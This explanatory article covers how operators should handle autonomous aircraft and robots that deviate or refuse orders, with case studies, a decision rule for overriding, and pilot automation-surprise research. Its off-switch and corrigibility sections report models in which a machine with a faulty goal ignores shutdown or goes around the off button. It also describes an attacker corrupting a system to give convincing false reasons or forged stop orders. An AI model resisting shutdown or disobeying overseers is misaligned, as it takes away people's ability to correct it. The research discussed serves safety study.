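# How operators should respond when an autonomous system refuses or deviates mid-mission

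## What does it mean for an autonomous system to refuse or deviate?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses some of its own actions toward a goal that a person has set, without step-by-step commands. Many drones, driverless vehicles and mobile robots are examples. Most work with an operator, the person who supervises the system during the mission and can command it. A deviation is any departure from the plan or from what the operator expected, whether or not it turns out to be correct. If the system declines an explicit order, the deviation is also a refusal. The operator can respond with an override, a command that stops or replaces what the system is doing, or with deference, letting the deviation stand. Sometimes there is time to ask for more information first.

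On 10 July 2013, the US Navy's X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet built by Northrop Grumman, deviated from a planned landing on the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush, about 70 miles off Virginia. It had already landed on the ship twice that day, the first carrier landings by an uncrewed jet. On its third approach, it was four miles behind the ship and about two minutes from landing when one of its three navigation computers gave a result that conflicted with the other two. The aircraft broke off the approach, flew past the carrier and later landed at Wallops Island, on the Virginia coast.

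Accounts differ on who made that happen. *Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013), a Military.com report, says the drone "was told to abort". A Navy statement in Ewing (2013), *Navy Wraps Drone Test After 2 Landings, 2 Aborts*, says the anomaly required a return to shore, as though no one had decided on it. A release from the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) a month later, *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase*, says only that the aircraft "diverted".

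In the clearest account, from the aviation magazine FlightGlobal, the X-47B could have landed on a single navigation computer but aborted because its programmers had coded it to do so in these circumstances. A human controller then chose to divert it instead of continuing. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Northrop Score Historic First With (Mostly) Successful X-47B Drone Carrier Landings* and Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* also describe an automatic wave-off (the naval term for breaking off a landing) followed by a human instruction to go ashore. *Glitch forces experimental U.S. drone ashore after historic carrier landing* (Alexander, 2013) adds that the aircraft climbed to a pre-set altitude and reported the problem, and that the controller looked at the information before deciding.

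These reports rely heavily on the same Navy officials, who briefed the press on 11 July, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Still, most of the conflict disappears if we treat the episode as two decisions. The aircraft broke off the approach without a command. People then gave up on the third landing and sent the aircraft to Wallops, so "told to abort" fairly describes only the second decision.

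Both steps were mostly planned in advance. In Sicard (2013), *Navy: Glitch In X-47B Test Only Proves Unmanned Aircraft's Reliability*, Captain Jaime Engdahl, the Navy's programme manager, attributed the wave-off to "pre-planned logic" and said the operator had chosen to follow the test plan. The wave-off was a deviation rather than a refusal, because nobody had ordered the aircraft to continue after the fault. It was also an easy case for the controller. The aircraft reported what had gone wrong, and the team flew five planned tests of the wave-off function over the programme's three periods at sea. The Aviationist, a military aviation site, still asked what would have happened if the aircraft had made the wrong decision.

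### Supervision and trust

The controller on the carrier was exercising supervisory control, in which a computer continuously and directly controls a physical process while a person watches displays and sends new instructions from time to time. Engineers also apply the term to power plants and industrial robots. Sheridan's *Automation* divided the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The X-47B flight had all six: a test plan and a coded abort rule beforehand, a controller who watched, read the fault report and sent the aircraft ashore, and engineers who went through the data afterwards. When a system deviates, diagnosis and intervention matter most, and the supervisor sometimes has to intervene before finishing the diagnosis.

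A newer example is the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed military jet that flies with crewed fighters and takes high-level orders from a person. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes a test of one such jet, the YFQ-42A. Once the autonomy mode was on, the jet spent more than four hours carrying out commands from an operator on the ground.

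How well a supervisor can predict such a machine depends on its software. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, describes autonomous systems as able to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. By that stricter standard, the X-47B's wave-off was automation, because the aircraft was following a programmed rule whose condition had been met. The broader definition covers both kinds of machine, but the difference between them matters a good deal for how an operator should interpret unexpected behavior.

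Operators also need situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For teams of people and machines, the National Academies extend the term to cover awareness of the environment, the wider system, and each member's tasks and condition. People who oversee automation have less of this awareness than people who do the task by hand, and they are slower to notice and understand problems. An automation surprise happens when automation does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user expected. The operator often has to start by working out what the machine was doing before it deviated.

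Two opposite habits can then distort the response. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues. The definition covers omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not detect it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine. Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to rely on a machine even when it would help.

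Accepting a system's output too readily and overriding it too readily are separate habits. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among the best informed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated and less prone to automation bias. It also found that reducing one habit does not automatically reduce the other, so an operator trained not to over-accept may still override too readily. Both experiments tested decision aids, which give advice and wait for a person to act. In a mid-mission deviation the system is already acting, so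 an operator who does nothing has in effect deferred to it.

Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts a system and how reliable the system is at the task at hand. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the act of depending on the system. Too much trust leads people to accept bad recommendations, and too little leads them to reject good ones. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* treats calibration as the accuracy of a judgement at a given moment, so it can change during a single mission.

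Appropriate reliance means deferring to the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, case by case. This requires more than calibrated trust. An operator with well-calibrated trust may know that a drone's route changes are sound nine times in ten, but not whether the current change is sound. Transparency can help the operator judge, because a transparent system reports its state, its reasons, its next actions and its uncertainty.

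### Why systems deviate

The simplest cause of deviation is a fault. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) recounts how six F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line in February 2007, apparently because their code could not handle the change of date. The F-22s had pilots aboard to fly them home. In April 2026, an uncrewed YFQ-42A crashed after its autopilot miscalculated weight and balance, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026).

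Bad sensor data can make fault-free software behave just as strangely. A vehicle that swerves around a nonexistent obstacle may be responding to a false reading exactly as its designers intended. Cross-checks like those the X-47B ran between its computers catch some of these errors, but they miss any error that reaches every computer in the same form.

A built-in limit is a rule that stops the machine or turns it away when some condition holds, regardless of the plan. Limits include a margin, so they sometimes act too early. When an automatic safety system intervenes without any real danger, engineers call this a nuisance activation. The X-47B's wave-off was arguably close to being one, since two working computers remained and one would have been enough. But Engdahl said the Navy wanted the extra margin because the aircraft was landing close to deck crew and other aircraft.

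A lost-link procedure is the set of actions an uncrewed vehicle takes on its own when it loses contact with its operator. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) notes that traditional aircraft then follow a fixed set of pre-approved actions, so people know beforehand what the aircraft will do. They need to know this because nobody can override the aircraft until the link returns.

A misunderstood order is harder to spot, because the machine is working properly toward something its operator did not quite mean. Search, a US Air Force test pilot, gives the example of a routine combat patrol in which one corner of the assigned area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would easily adjust the route. An autonomous aircraft may cut the corner to cover more ground, even though its operator expected it to follow the boundary. Whether it has misread the order or found a better plan depends on why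 the operator wanted it to follow the boundary. Software that searches many possible routes will sometimes find one the operator never considered, which is much of the reason for buying such software.

In 2023 a story spread that a US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation because the operator kept vetoing its strikes. The scenario was only a thought experiment. Navy Times (2023) reported that the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, whose conference remarks had started the story, admitted he had misspoken.

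The last cause is deliberate refusal, in which the software receives the order intact but rejects it after checking it against a rule, a goal or a forecast of harm. Calling the refusal deliberate does not imply that the software has a mind. Wood discusses the "disciplined initiative" test, a benchmark for autonomous weapons from Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College. It concerns justified disobedience, in which a soldier or a machine changes its orders to serve a larger aim. A refusal can therefore be right, but operators cannot tell over the radio whether it rests on a bad forecast.

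Causes can also combine, as in the X-47B, where a fault tripped a built-in limit. When an aircraft turns off its assigned course, the reason may be a dead sensor, a limit, a garbled order or a better route. The cause affects what the operator can expect next. After a fault, the next manoeuvre is suspect too, but a limit should stop constraining the aircraft once the condition that triggered it clears.

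### The unexpected but correct deviation

Operators rarely know the cause of a deviation at first. It helps to sort deviations instead by whether the operator had good reason to expect the behaviour and whether it was correct, meaning that it served the mission's purpose within the limits of safety and law.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The X-47B breaks off its landing after a computer fault, as its code prescribes. | A safety system with a record of false alarms intervenes again when there is no danger. |
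| **Unexpected** | A patrol aircraft cuts a corner, covers more ground and stays out of closed airspace. | An aircraft turns the wrong way in its test area and risks a collision. |

An operator can tell immediately which row a deviation belongs to, because the row depends only on whether the deviation surprised them. The column depends on whether the deviation is correct, and the facts needed to judge that may take minutes to establish. In the top row, crews can compensate for this delay by writing procedures in advance for behaviour they know about, good or bad. In the bottom row, correct and incorrect deviations are equally surprising, so surprise doesn't help the operator tell them apart. An operator who overrides every surprising deviation will stop all the incorrect ones but will also lose the benefit of every correct one.

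That habit made sense for older software, where behaviour the engineers had written no rule for was almost certainly a malfunction. Search points out that current procedures still assume this, despite the arrival of what it calls "machine behavior that is both correct and unexpected". Operators are also slow to unlearn the habit. They usually see the consequences when they defer to a bad manoeuvre, but when they override a good one, nobody learns what it would have achieved unless someone replays it in a simulator.

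Operators may be especially likely to override an unusual but correct action when the system is very capable. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) started from the idea that people correct a robot according to how much they trust it, and found strong evidence for the inverse of several hypotheses based on that idea. The paper suggests that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at any sign that it may fall short, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. This explanation came after the results and still needs its own test.

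Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, encountered an example of the neighbouring cell, where the surprising behaviour was a mistake. The U.S. Air Force keeps the autonomy software of these jets separate from the airframe so that it can run on aircraft from different makers. The first time this software controlled one of the jets in live flight, it had to hold an altitude and an airspeed and work out which way to turn to stay inside a defined area. This would have been easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot. The aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, and Search commanded it onto a pre-planned heading.

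The override was clearly right because a safe heading was ready, an expert was on call, and letting the turn continue would have gained the mission little. But Search's stated reason concerned the next turn as much as the last one. The new heading lowered the chance that the aircraft would go somewhere the team did not expect and hit another aircraft. Unpredictability was enough to justify stepping in. Over a battlefield, the same reasoning would also lead operators to stop the patrol aircraft that cuts its corner to good effect, which is why Search wants a manual that teaches operators to judge surprises on their merits.

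The aircraft have taken on more tasks since that flight. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that CCAs had flown together and carried out long-range air combat tactics using Shield AI's Hivemind software. By December a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). A human operator still decides whether to release any weapon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The software has more room to surprise the person in charge in how it flies the aircraft. Search notes that this person may be in a fighter at full speed, with attention to spare for one command every five minutes.

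## When is it right to override, to defer or to wait?

An operator who sees a surprising deviation usually cannot tell whether it is correct, but can compare the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the deviation is right, given what the operator can see at that moment. Let W be the loss from deferring to a wrong deviation, and R the loss from overriding a right one, each measured relative to the better choice.

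Deferring does harm only if the deviation is wrong, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. Overriding does harm only if the deviation is right, so its expected loss is p × R. The operator should override when p × R is smaller than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

p < W / (W + R)

The fraction on the right is the override threshold. It depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, so nobody has to put a price on a lost aircraft to use it. An operator only needs to judge, for example, that wrongly deferring would be ten times as bad as wrongly overriding.

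Engineers have used the same kind of reasoning to divide work between people and machines. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It combines the prior probability of a failure, how often each misses failures or raises false alarms, and the benefit or harm of each outcome. Designers can apply this criterion before a system enters service, whereas an operator applies the override threshold to a single deviation as it happens.

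R covers all the consequences of an override, including the risk that the replacement command is a bad one. It is smaller for a test pilot with a safe heading ready than for an operator who has to improvise. Refusals often carry different risks from active manoeuvres. If a system wrongly declines to release a weapon, the operator may be able to repeat the order a minute later, but forcing through an order that the system was right to decline may do permanent harm. When an aircraft refuses to climb away from a mountain, however, waiting may be more dangerous than overriding.

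### How likely is a surprising deviation to be right?

A system's overall reliability is a poor guide to p. The numbers in the following example, including those in the later steps, are illustrative. A system is faulty in 2% of missions, and when faulty it deviates half the time, always wrongly. There is a good reason to deviate in 1% of missions, and a healthy system acts on it 90% of the time and never deviates without one.

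Over 100,000 missions, the system is faulty in 2,000 and deviates wrongly in 1,000 of those. A good reason to deviate comes up in 1,000 missions. The system is healthy in 980 of these and deviates correctly in 882. Operators therefore see 1,882 deviations, and 882 of them, about 47%, are right.

So a surprising deviation is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though the system is sound in 98% of missions. In most of those missions, nothing surprising happens. Once the system deviates, p depends on how often it deviates for good reasons compared with how often it deviates because of a fault, and both are rare.

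Small changes in those rates change p a lot. If engineers cut the fault rate from 2% to 0.5%, p rises to about 78%. If good reasons come up in only one mission in a thousand, as they might on a quiet patrol, p falls to about 8% with no change to the system. So the same turn by the same aircraft deserves more benefit of the doubt where the situation changes quickly.

The right choice then depends on how bad each mistake would be. At p = 0.47, an operator should override if wrongly deferring is ten times as bad as wrongly overriding, and defer if the ratio is reversed.

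| W | R | Override threshold | Best choice at p = 0.47 | Expected loss | Expected loss after a free query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | Override | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.09 | Defer | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | Override | 4.7 | 2.0 |

In the top row, an operator who follows the rule will judge well every time and still override all 882 correct deviations. The available information doesn't allow appropriate reliance in every case. Anyone who measures operators against the threshold therefore has to count a reasonable override of a correct deviation differently from a careless one.

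### When is it worth asking first?

The last column of the table applies when the operator can ask the system why it deviated. Suppose the system gives a checkable reason, such as a newly closed piece of airspace, in 80% of right deviations and 20% of wrong ones. Then p rises from 47% to 78% if the system gives such a reason and falls to 18% if it doesn't.

When W and R are both 10, the threshold is 0.5, so the operator defers if the query returns a reason and overrides if it doesn't. This choice is wrong one time in five, which reduces the expected loss from 4.7 to 2.0. The query is therefore worth sending if the delay adds a loss of less than 2.7.

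In the two lopsided cases, the operator would do the same thing whatever the answer to the query, because a probability of 78% is still below the threshold of 91%, and 18% is still above 9%. With these numbers, a query can change the decision only if W is between about 0.22 and 3.5 times R. When W is 10 and R is 1, the operator would need a reason that turns up at least eleven times as often in right deviations as in wrong ones, and this one turns up only four times as often. A reason is therefore most useful if a faulty system could rarely produce it.

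How much the delay matters depends on what the system does in the meantime. If it continues the deviation, a wrong manoeuvre may cause damage before the reply comes. If the aircraft can circle at a safe altitude, asking may use only some extra fuel. It is often worth ordering a hold before asking the question.

### The same problem from the machine's side

The designer of an autonomous system has to decide when it should defer to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot that is considering an action worth U to the human. The robot's only aim is to maximise value for the human, but it does not know U, only a probability distribution over it. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot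 off.

Suppose the human is rational, meaning that the human allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Compared with the better of acting at once and switching off, the robot's gain from waiting is:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's uncertainty. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. A robot with this uncertainty gains by letting the human stop it, because the human stops it only when that helps.

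In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A software assistant can book its user an expensive hotel, whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance of approval, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the assistant is 90% sure the user would approve. Asking is then worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40, so the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

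That matters because real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. To model milder errors, they let the human allow the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). When β is near zero the human is almost perfectly rational, and when it is very large the human decides almost at random. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting becomes:

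Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of permission rises with U, so it reflects how well the human's decisions match what is good. Pr(C) is the chance that the human reverses the robot's best guess, which benefits the robot if the correction is informed and harms it if the correction is random.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) reduced this to a simple test, in which the robot does at least as well by waiting exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). Here μ is the value the robot expects from an action, σ is its uncertainty about that value, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The less uncertain the robot is, the more reliable the person must be for the robot to wait. Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 10. With σ = 10, it should wait if β is at most 5, and a person at that limit would wrongly stop the action about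 12% of the time. With σ = 5, β can be at most 1.25, and a person at that limit would make the same mistake only about once in 3,000 times.

The general pattern does not depend on the bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) found that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and whatever the pattern of human irrationality. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled a robot that learns a person's preferences from their choices, including mistaken choices between similar options. They too found that the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

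Designers can make a machine too uncertain, though. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Obedience to an imperfect operator

If waiting for permission can be a mistake, so can following every order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order in each round and may do something else. They defined its autonomy advantage as:

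A = E[reward from the robot's own choice − reward from obeying the order]

Milli and colleagues compared a robot that always obeys with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then picks the best action on that estimate. They proved that the second robot's advantage over the first is never negative, and that the two behave the same only if the human is rational. The second robot does better because many orders together reveal a person's aims more reliably than the latest one does, so it can recognise an occasional slip. Its eventual advantage is larger when the human is more error-prone, though it also takes longer to learn from noisier orders.

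The proof assumes that the human and the robot share a goal that only the human knows, and that the robot's model of the human is accurate. It also assumes that each round is independent, so a bad choice now does not affect later ones. The assumption about accuracy is the weakest. The simulated humans cared about ten features of each action, and when the robot's model left some of them out, the robot could disobey too often and do worse than if it had followed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

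An aircraft whose software has no representation of a diplomatic boundary could treat repeated orders to stay west of a line as operator error. Milli and colleagues propose a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while testing whether its model can account for each one. If it often cannot, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulation, the check helped when the model was missing features and did no harm otherwise. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

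*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) extends the concern about wrong models. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals while trying to serve them. In Carey's game, the machine has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. The error can make an outcome worth −50 to the human look like a large gain, and the machine then has no reason to obey a shutdown order. This happens in 5% of games, often enough to make the game's expected value negative. With the machine hard-coded to shut down on command, the human could secure an expected value of 0.9. But this protection failed when the machine could gain by going around the point where the button worked.

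Neth's objection applies even if the machine's model is correct. In the hotel example with the range from −10 to 90, suppose a noisy line or a dishonest user makes the answer misleading with probability ε. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which drops below 40, the value of booking without asking, once ε passes about 1.2%. Neth explains that deferring differs from learning because a machine that defers must act on the answer even if it has good reason to think the answer is wrong. Whether the machine defers then depends on its prior beliefs, which designers may find as hard to get right as the goals themselves.

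A machine may also know something that its operator does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the software assistant knows which system its deletion code works on. Running old-system code on the new system fails harmlessly, but running new-system code on the old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always waits for approval, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs old-system code at once and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75, even though the person is perfectly rational.

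In that model, the person can safely make every decision if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues also show that limited communication can make the best strategy less deferential than no communication would, so a short reason code from an aircraft will not necessarily make its software more likely to wait.

All these models except Carey's and Milli's cover only a single decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that if there are later rounds, a machine that shuts down loses the chance to learn and act in them. Most of the models also include no penalty for human feedback, though in a real mission feedback takes up the operator's attention.

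*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a different design that puts deference and a working off switch ahead of the task in a strict order of priority, so no gain on the task can outweigh them. It guarantees a limit on the chance of a violation in tasks with many steps and incomplete information, even if the machine has learned its priorities imperfectly. Such a machine would presumably wait in the file-deletion case and accept the lower payoff, which is probably a good trade for a vehicle that can kill people. Carey's result is also a reason to build the override as a small, separately verified component, since a machine with a faulty goal will judge the order to stop by that same goal.

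### What the rule leaves out

The threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of p, and nobody has the data to estimate p well for new systems. Search wants operators to rely more on measured probabilities than on intuition, and suggests using simulators to measure how reliable the software is at each task. He also warns that live sensor data may be worse than the training data, and that a bug in the latest update can undo any amount of good training.

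A rough range for p is sometimes enough. If the operator can only place p between 0.2 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.91 still means override and a threshold of 0.09 still means defer. A threshold of 0.5 falls inside the range, so the answer is unclear. The operator could then compare the worst cases. If W and R are both 10, the expected loss is at most 8 from deferring and at most 7 from overriding, which slightly favours overriding. Designers should be careful about building this kind of caution into the machine itself. Neth notes that decision rules that avoid unknown odds can also lead a machine to turn down free information, including information about what its operator wants.

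Operators can run out of time before they have estimated the consequences of each option. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines a hypothetical air traffic control tool that recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. One failure it lists is a sound recommendation that takes the controller so long to understand that the benefit is lost. After a few such experiences, controllers may start to ignore the tool, or to follow it without understanding it. When operators have only seconds to act, planners have to compare the consequences beforehand and give them a fixed response for each situation, as aviation authorities have done for the airliner collision-avoidance system TCAS.

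When an operator supervises several aircraft, each query from one takes attention away from the others. Search puts the number of drones one person can handle at one when landing by joystick and potentially hundreds when managing patrols in fixed areas. The consequences of one aircraft's action also depend on what the others do. Two aircraft may each have good reason to move into the same clear corridor, then collide because both did. Agrawal and colleagues proved that two machines that would each defer alone will also defer as a pair if the values of their actions simply add up. If the actions interact in other ways, the pair may stop deferring. Seeing a second aircraft make the same surprising turn also offers little reassurance if both run the same software, since one bug could explain both turns.

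An attacker can undermine the calculation more directly. Suppose they corrupt the system so that 80% of wrong deviations come with a convincing reason, the same share as right ones. The operator then learns nothing by asking. An operator who does not know this, and still defers whenever the system gives a convincing reason, has an expected loss of about 5.2, compared with 4.7 for not asking. The attacker can also time a wrong deviation to do the most damage, which raises W just as p falls. If the attacker controls the link, the override may never arrive, and a machine built to obey every stop order will obey a forged one. Strict obedience therefore requires a way to authenticate orders. An operator who suspects an attack should check the aircraft's reasons against a source independent of the aircraft, such as a separate radar.

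## What have pilots learned from automation that did something unexpected?

The override threshold helps only if the operator has noticed the deviation and has an override that works. Some airline crews have flown on for minutes without realising that the automation was doing something they had not intended. Others saw the problem at once, but the usual way of stopping it had no effect.

### How an automation surprise develops

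Most of the research concerns the flight management system, which flies an airliner automatically on instructions from its pilots. Pilots can enter a complete route or set single targets, such as a heading or an altitude. Engineers call each way of controlling the aircraft a mode. The system changes mode when a pilot presses a button, but also by itself, for example when it reaches a target altitude.

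Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how automation surprises develop. They start with something small, such as a pilot's wrong entry or a mode change that the system makes in response to a sensor reading. The displays show the new state only weakly, and the crew usually miss it and from then on misunderstand what state the system is in. They tend to realize this only when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have too little time to recover.

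*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a typical example reported by an airline crew. The pilots had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet. Air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, but they did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, with the autopilot and autothrottles engaged. By the time the pilots worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer commanded a descent rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. That set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

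Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise people when it acts without an immediate command, they don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback. An autonomous aircraft meets the first condition by design. Woods and Sarter also point out that automation takes more work to manage when a flight is already going badly, so operators have to diagnose the machine when they have the least attention to spare.

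### How well pilots know their automation

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with more hours on the aircraft reported fewer surprises. The low response rate may have inflated these shares, since pilots whom the automation had surprised had more reason to reply.

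Pilots also described what had happened, and twenty-eight of their reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. In the most common case, a pilot had set the autopilot to a fixed rate of climb or descent that was too steep for the aircraft to hold its speed. The system then switched to another mode to protect the speed, and the rate changed sharply. Six reports came from pilots who could not get out of the approach mode, which guides the aircraft down to the runway. One crew had to turn away at short notice, tried two other modes without success, and then switched off all the automatic flight systems.

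The researchers also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered the routine steps, but even late in training many could not apply what they knew to an unfamiliar situation. A pilot who could describe what the autothrottles did during a normal takeoff might not be able to say what they would do during an aborted one.

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator, 14 with experience on the aircraft and six near the end of their training. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers introduced problems and asked questions. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks. But when the researchers asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottles. Below 64 knots, the autothrottles would have pushed the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them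 back. One of the four who gave the right answer did not know why the step mattered.

The pilots were answering a question, and in a real takeoff some might have held the throttles back by hand. But the same gap appeared with the approach mode. Only three of the 20 could name all three ways of leaving it once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams. Seven knew of none, and another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked. An operator can therefore judge a deviation correctly and still press a button that does nothing. When the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the indications had disappeared from the display in front of them.

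Pilots of the newer Airbus A320, which has more autonomy and authority than early computerised cockpits, also told researchers that the automation had surprised them.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked airline pilots to explain events in which the automation had worked properly but surprised the crew. They had 178 usable questionnaires, each covering three of five events. In the easiest event to explain, an aircraft turned sharply towards the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline and flew straight through it. About 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations, probably because a person flying by hand could make the same mistake.

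About half the pilots could explain why an aircraft kept climbing after its pilot had set a lower altitude. The system had already begun to capture the earlier target and no longer responded to new ones, a behavior with no equivalent in manual flight. Only 21% could explain why an aircraft missed a height restriction during a programmed descent, which depends on calculations the crew cannot see. The captains averaged over 9,000 hours in automated aircraft, but pilots with more flying experience did not give better answers. The pilots answered on paper, without the pressure of a flight but also without its displays.

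These studies show what pilots misunderstand, but not how many surprises occur per flight or how serious they are. Woods and Sarter report that breakdowns between crews and automation happen occasionally in airline service and that most have no significant consequences.

### Startle, surprise and persistence

Startle and surprise affect an operator differently, though pilots often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a brief reflex, such as a flinch at a sudden bang or jolt. It may interrupt what a person is doing, and a short pause helps. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they observe. It can last until they find an explanation, so a surprised operator needs information. For example, a descent that fails to begin may surprise a crew without startling them.

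Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, tested how people cope with surprise. They designed an autopilot, used a mathematical model to find mode changes that a pilot might miss, and put ten general aviation pilots through three of these in a simulator. The pilots knew that abnormal events were coming and had practised recovering from each one.

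| What the autopilot did | Pilots affected | Noticed | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed towards other traffic instead of staying level, to avoid flying too fast | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, just below the target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off during a descent, because a speed limit conflicted with the altitude setting | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Eight pilots climbed towards the other aircraft. All eight said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the mode change or the altitude error, although one had shown signs of noticing at the time. They had been busy entering instructions from air traffic control. When the autopilot disconnected, everyone saw the altitude continue to rise, but they took between 3 and 37 seconds to do anything useful, even though they only had to press the autopilot button.

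In the last conflict, only one pilot reported understanding what had happened. The others thought the autopilot had failed, but it had followed its rules exactly. Search describes a similar habit among operators of uncrewed aircraft, who treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. The sample was small, the pilots had less experience of automation than airline crews, and everyone met the conflicts in the same order. Still, many pilots missed or misread events they had rehearsed within the previous hour or so.

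Operators who notice a conflict can become absorbed in it. In earlier simulator experiments, Dehais and other colleagues found that pilots in conflict may persist with a course of action that is not working. Pizziol and colleagues assume that solving the conflict takes up most of the pilots' attention, so that they stop monitoring basic readings and may even miss alarms. A crew can therefore lose an airworthy aircraft over a minor conflict with its autopilot. It is often safer to stop diagnosing and switch to a simpler, more direct form of control, as the 737 crew did when they turned off all the automatic flight systems. That requires a form of control that the automation cannot counteract.

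### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

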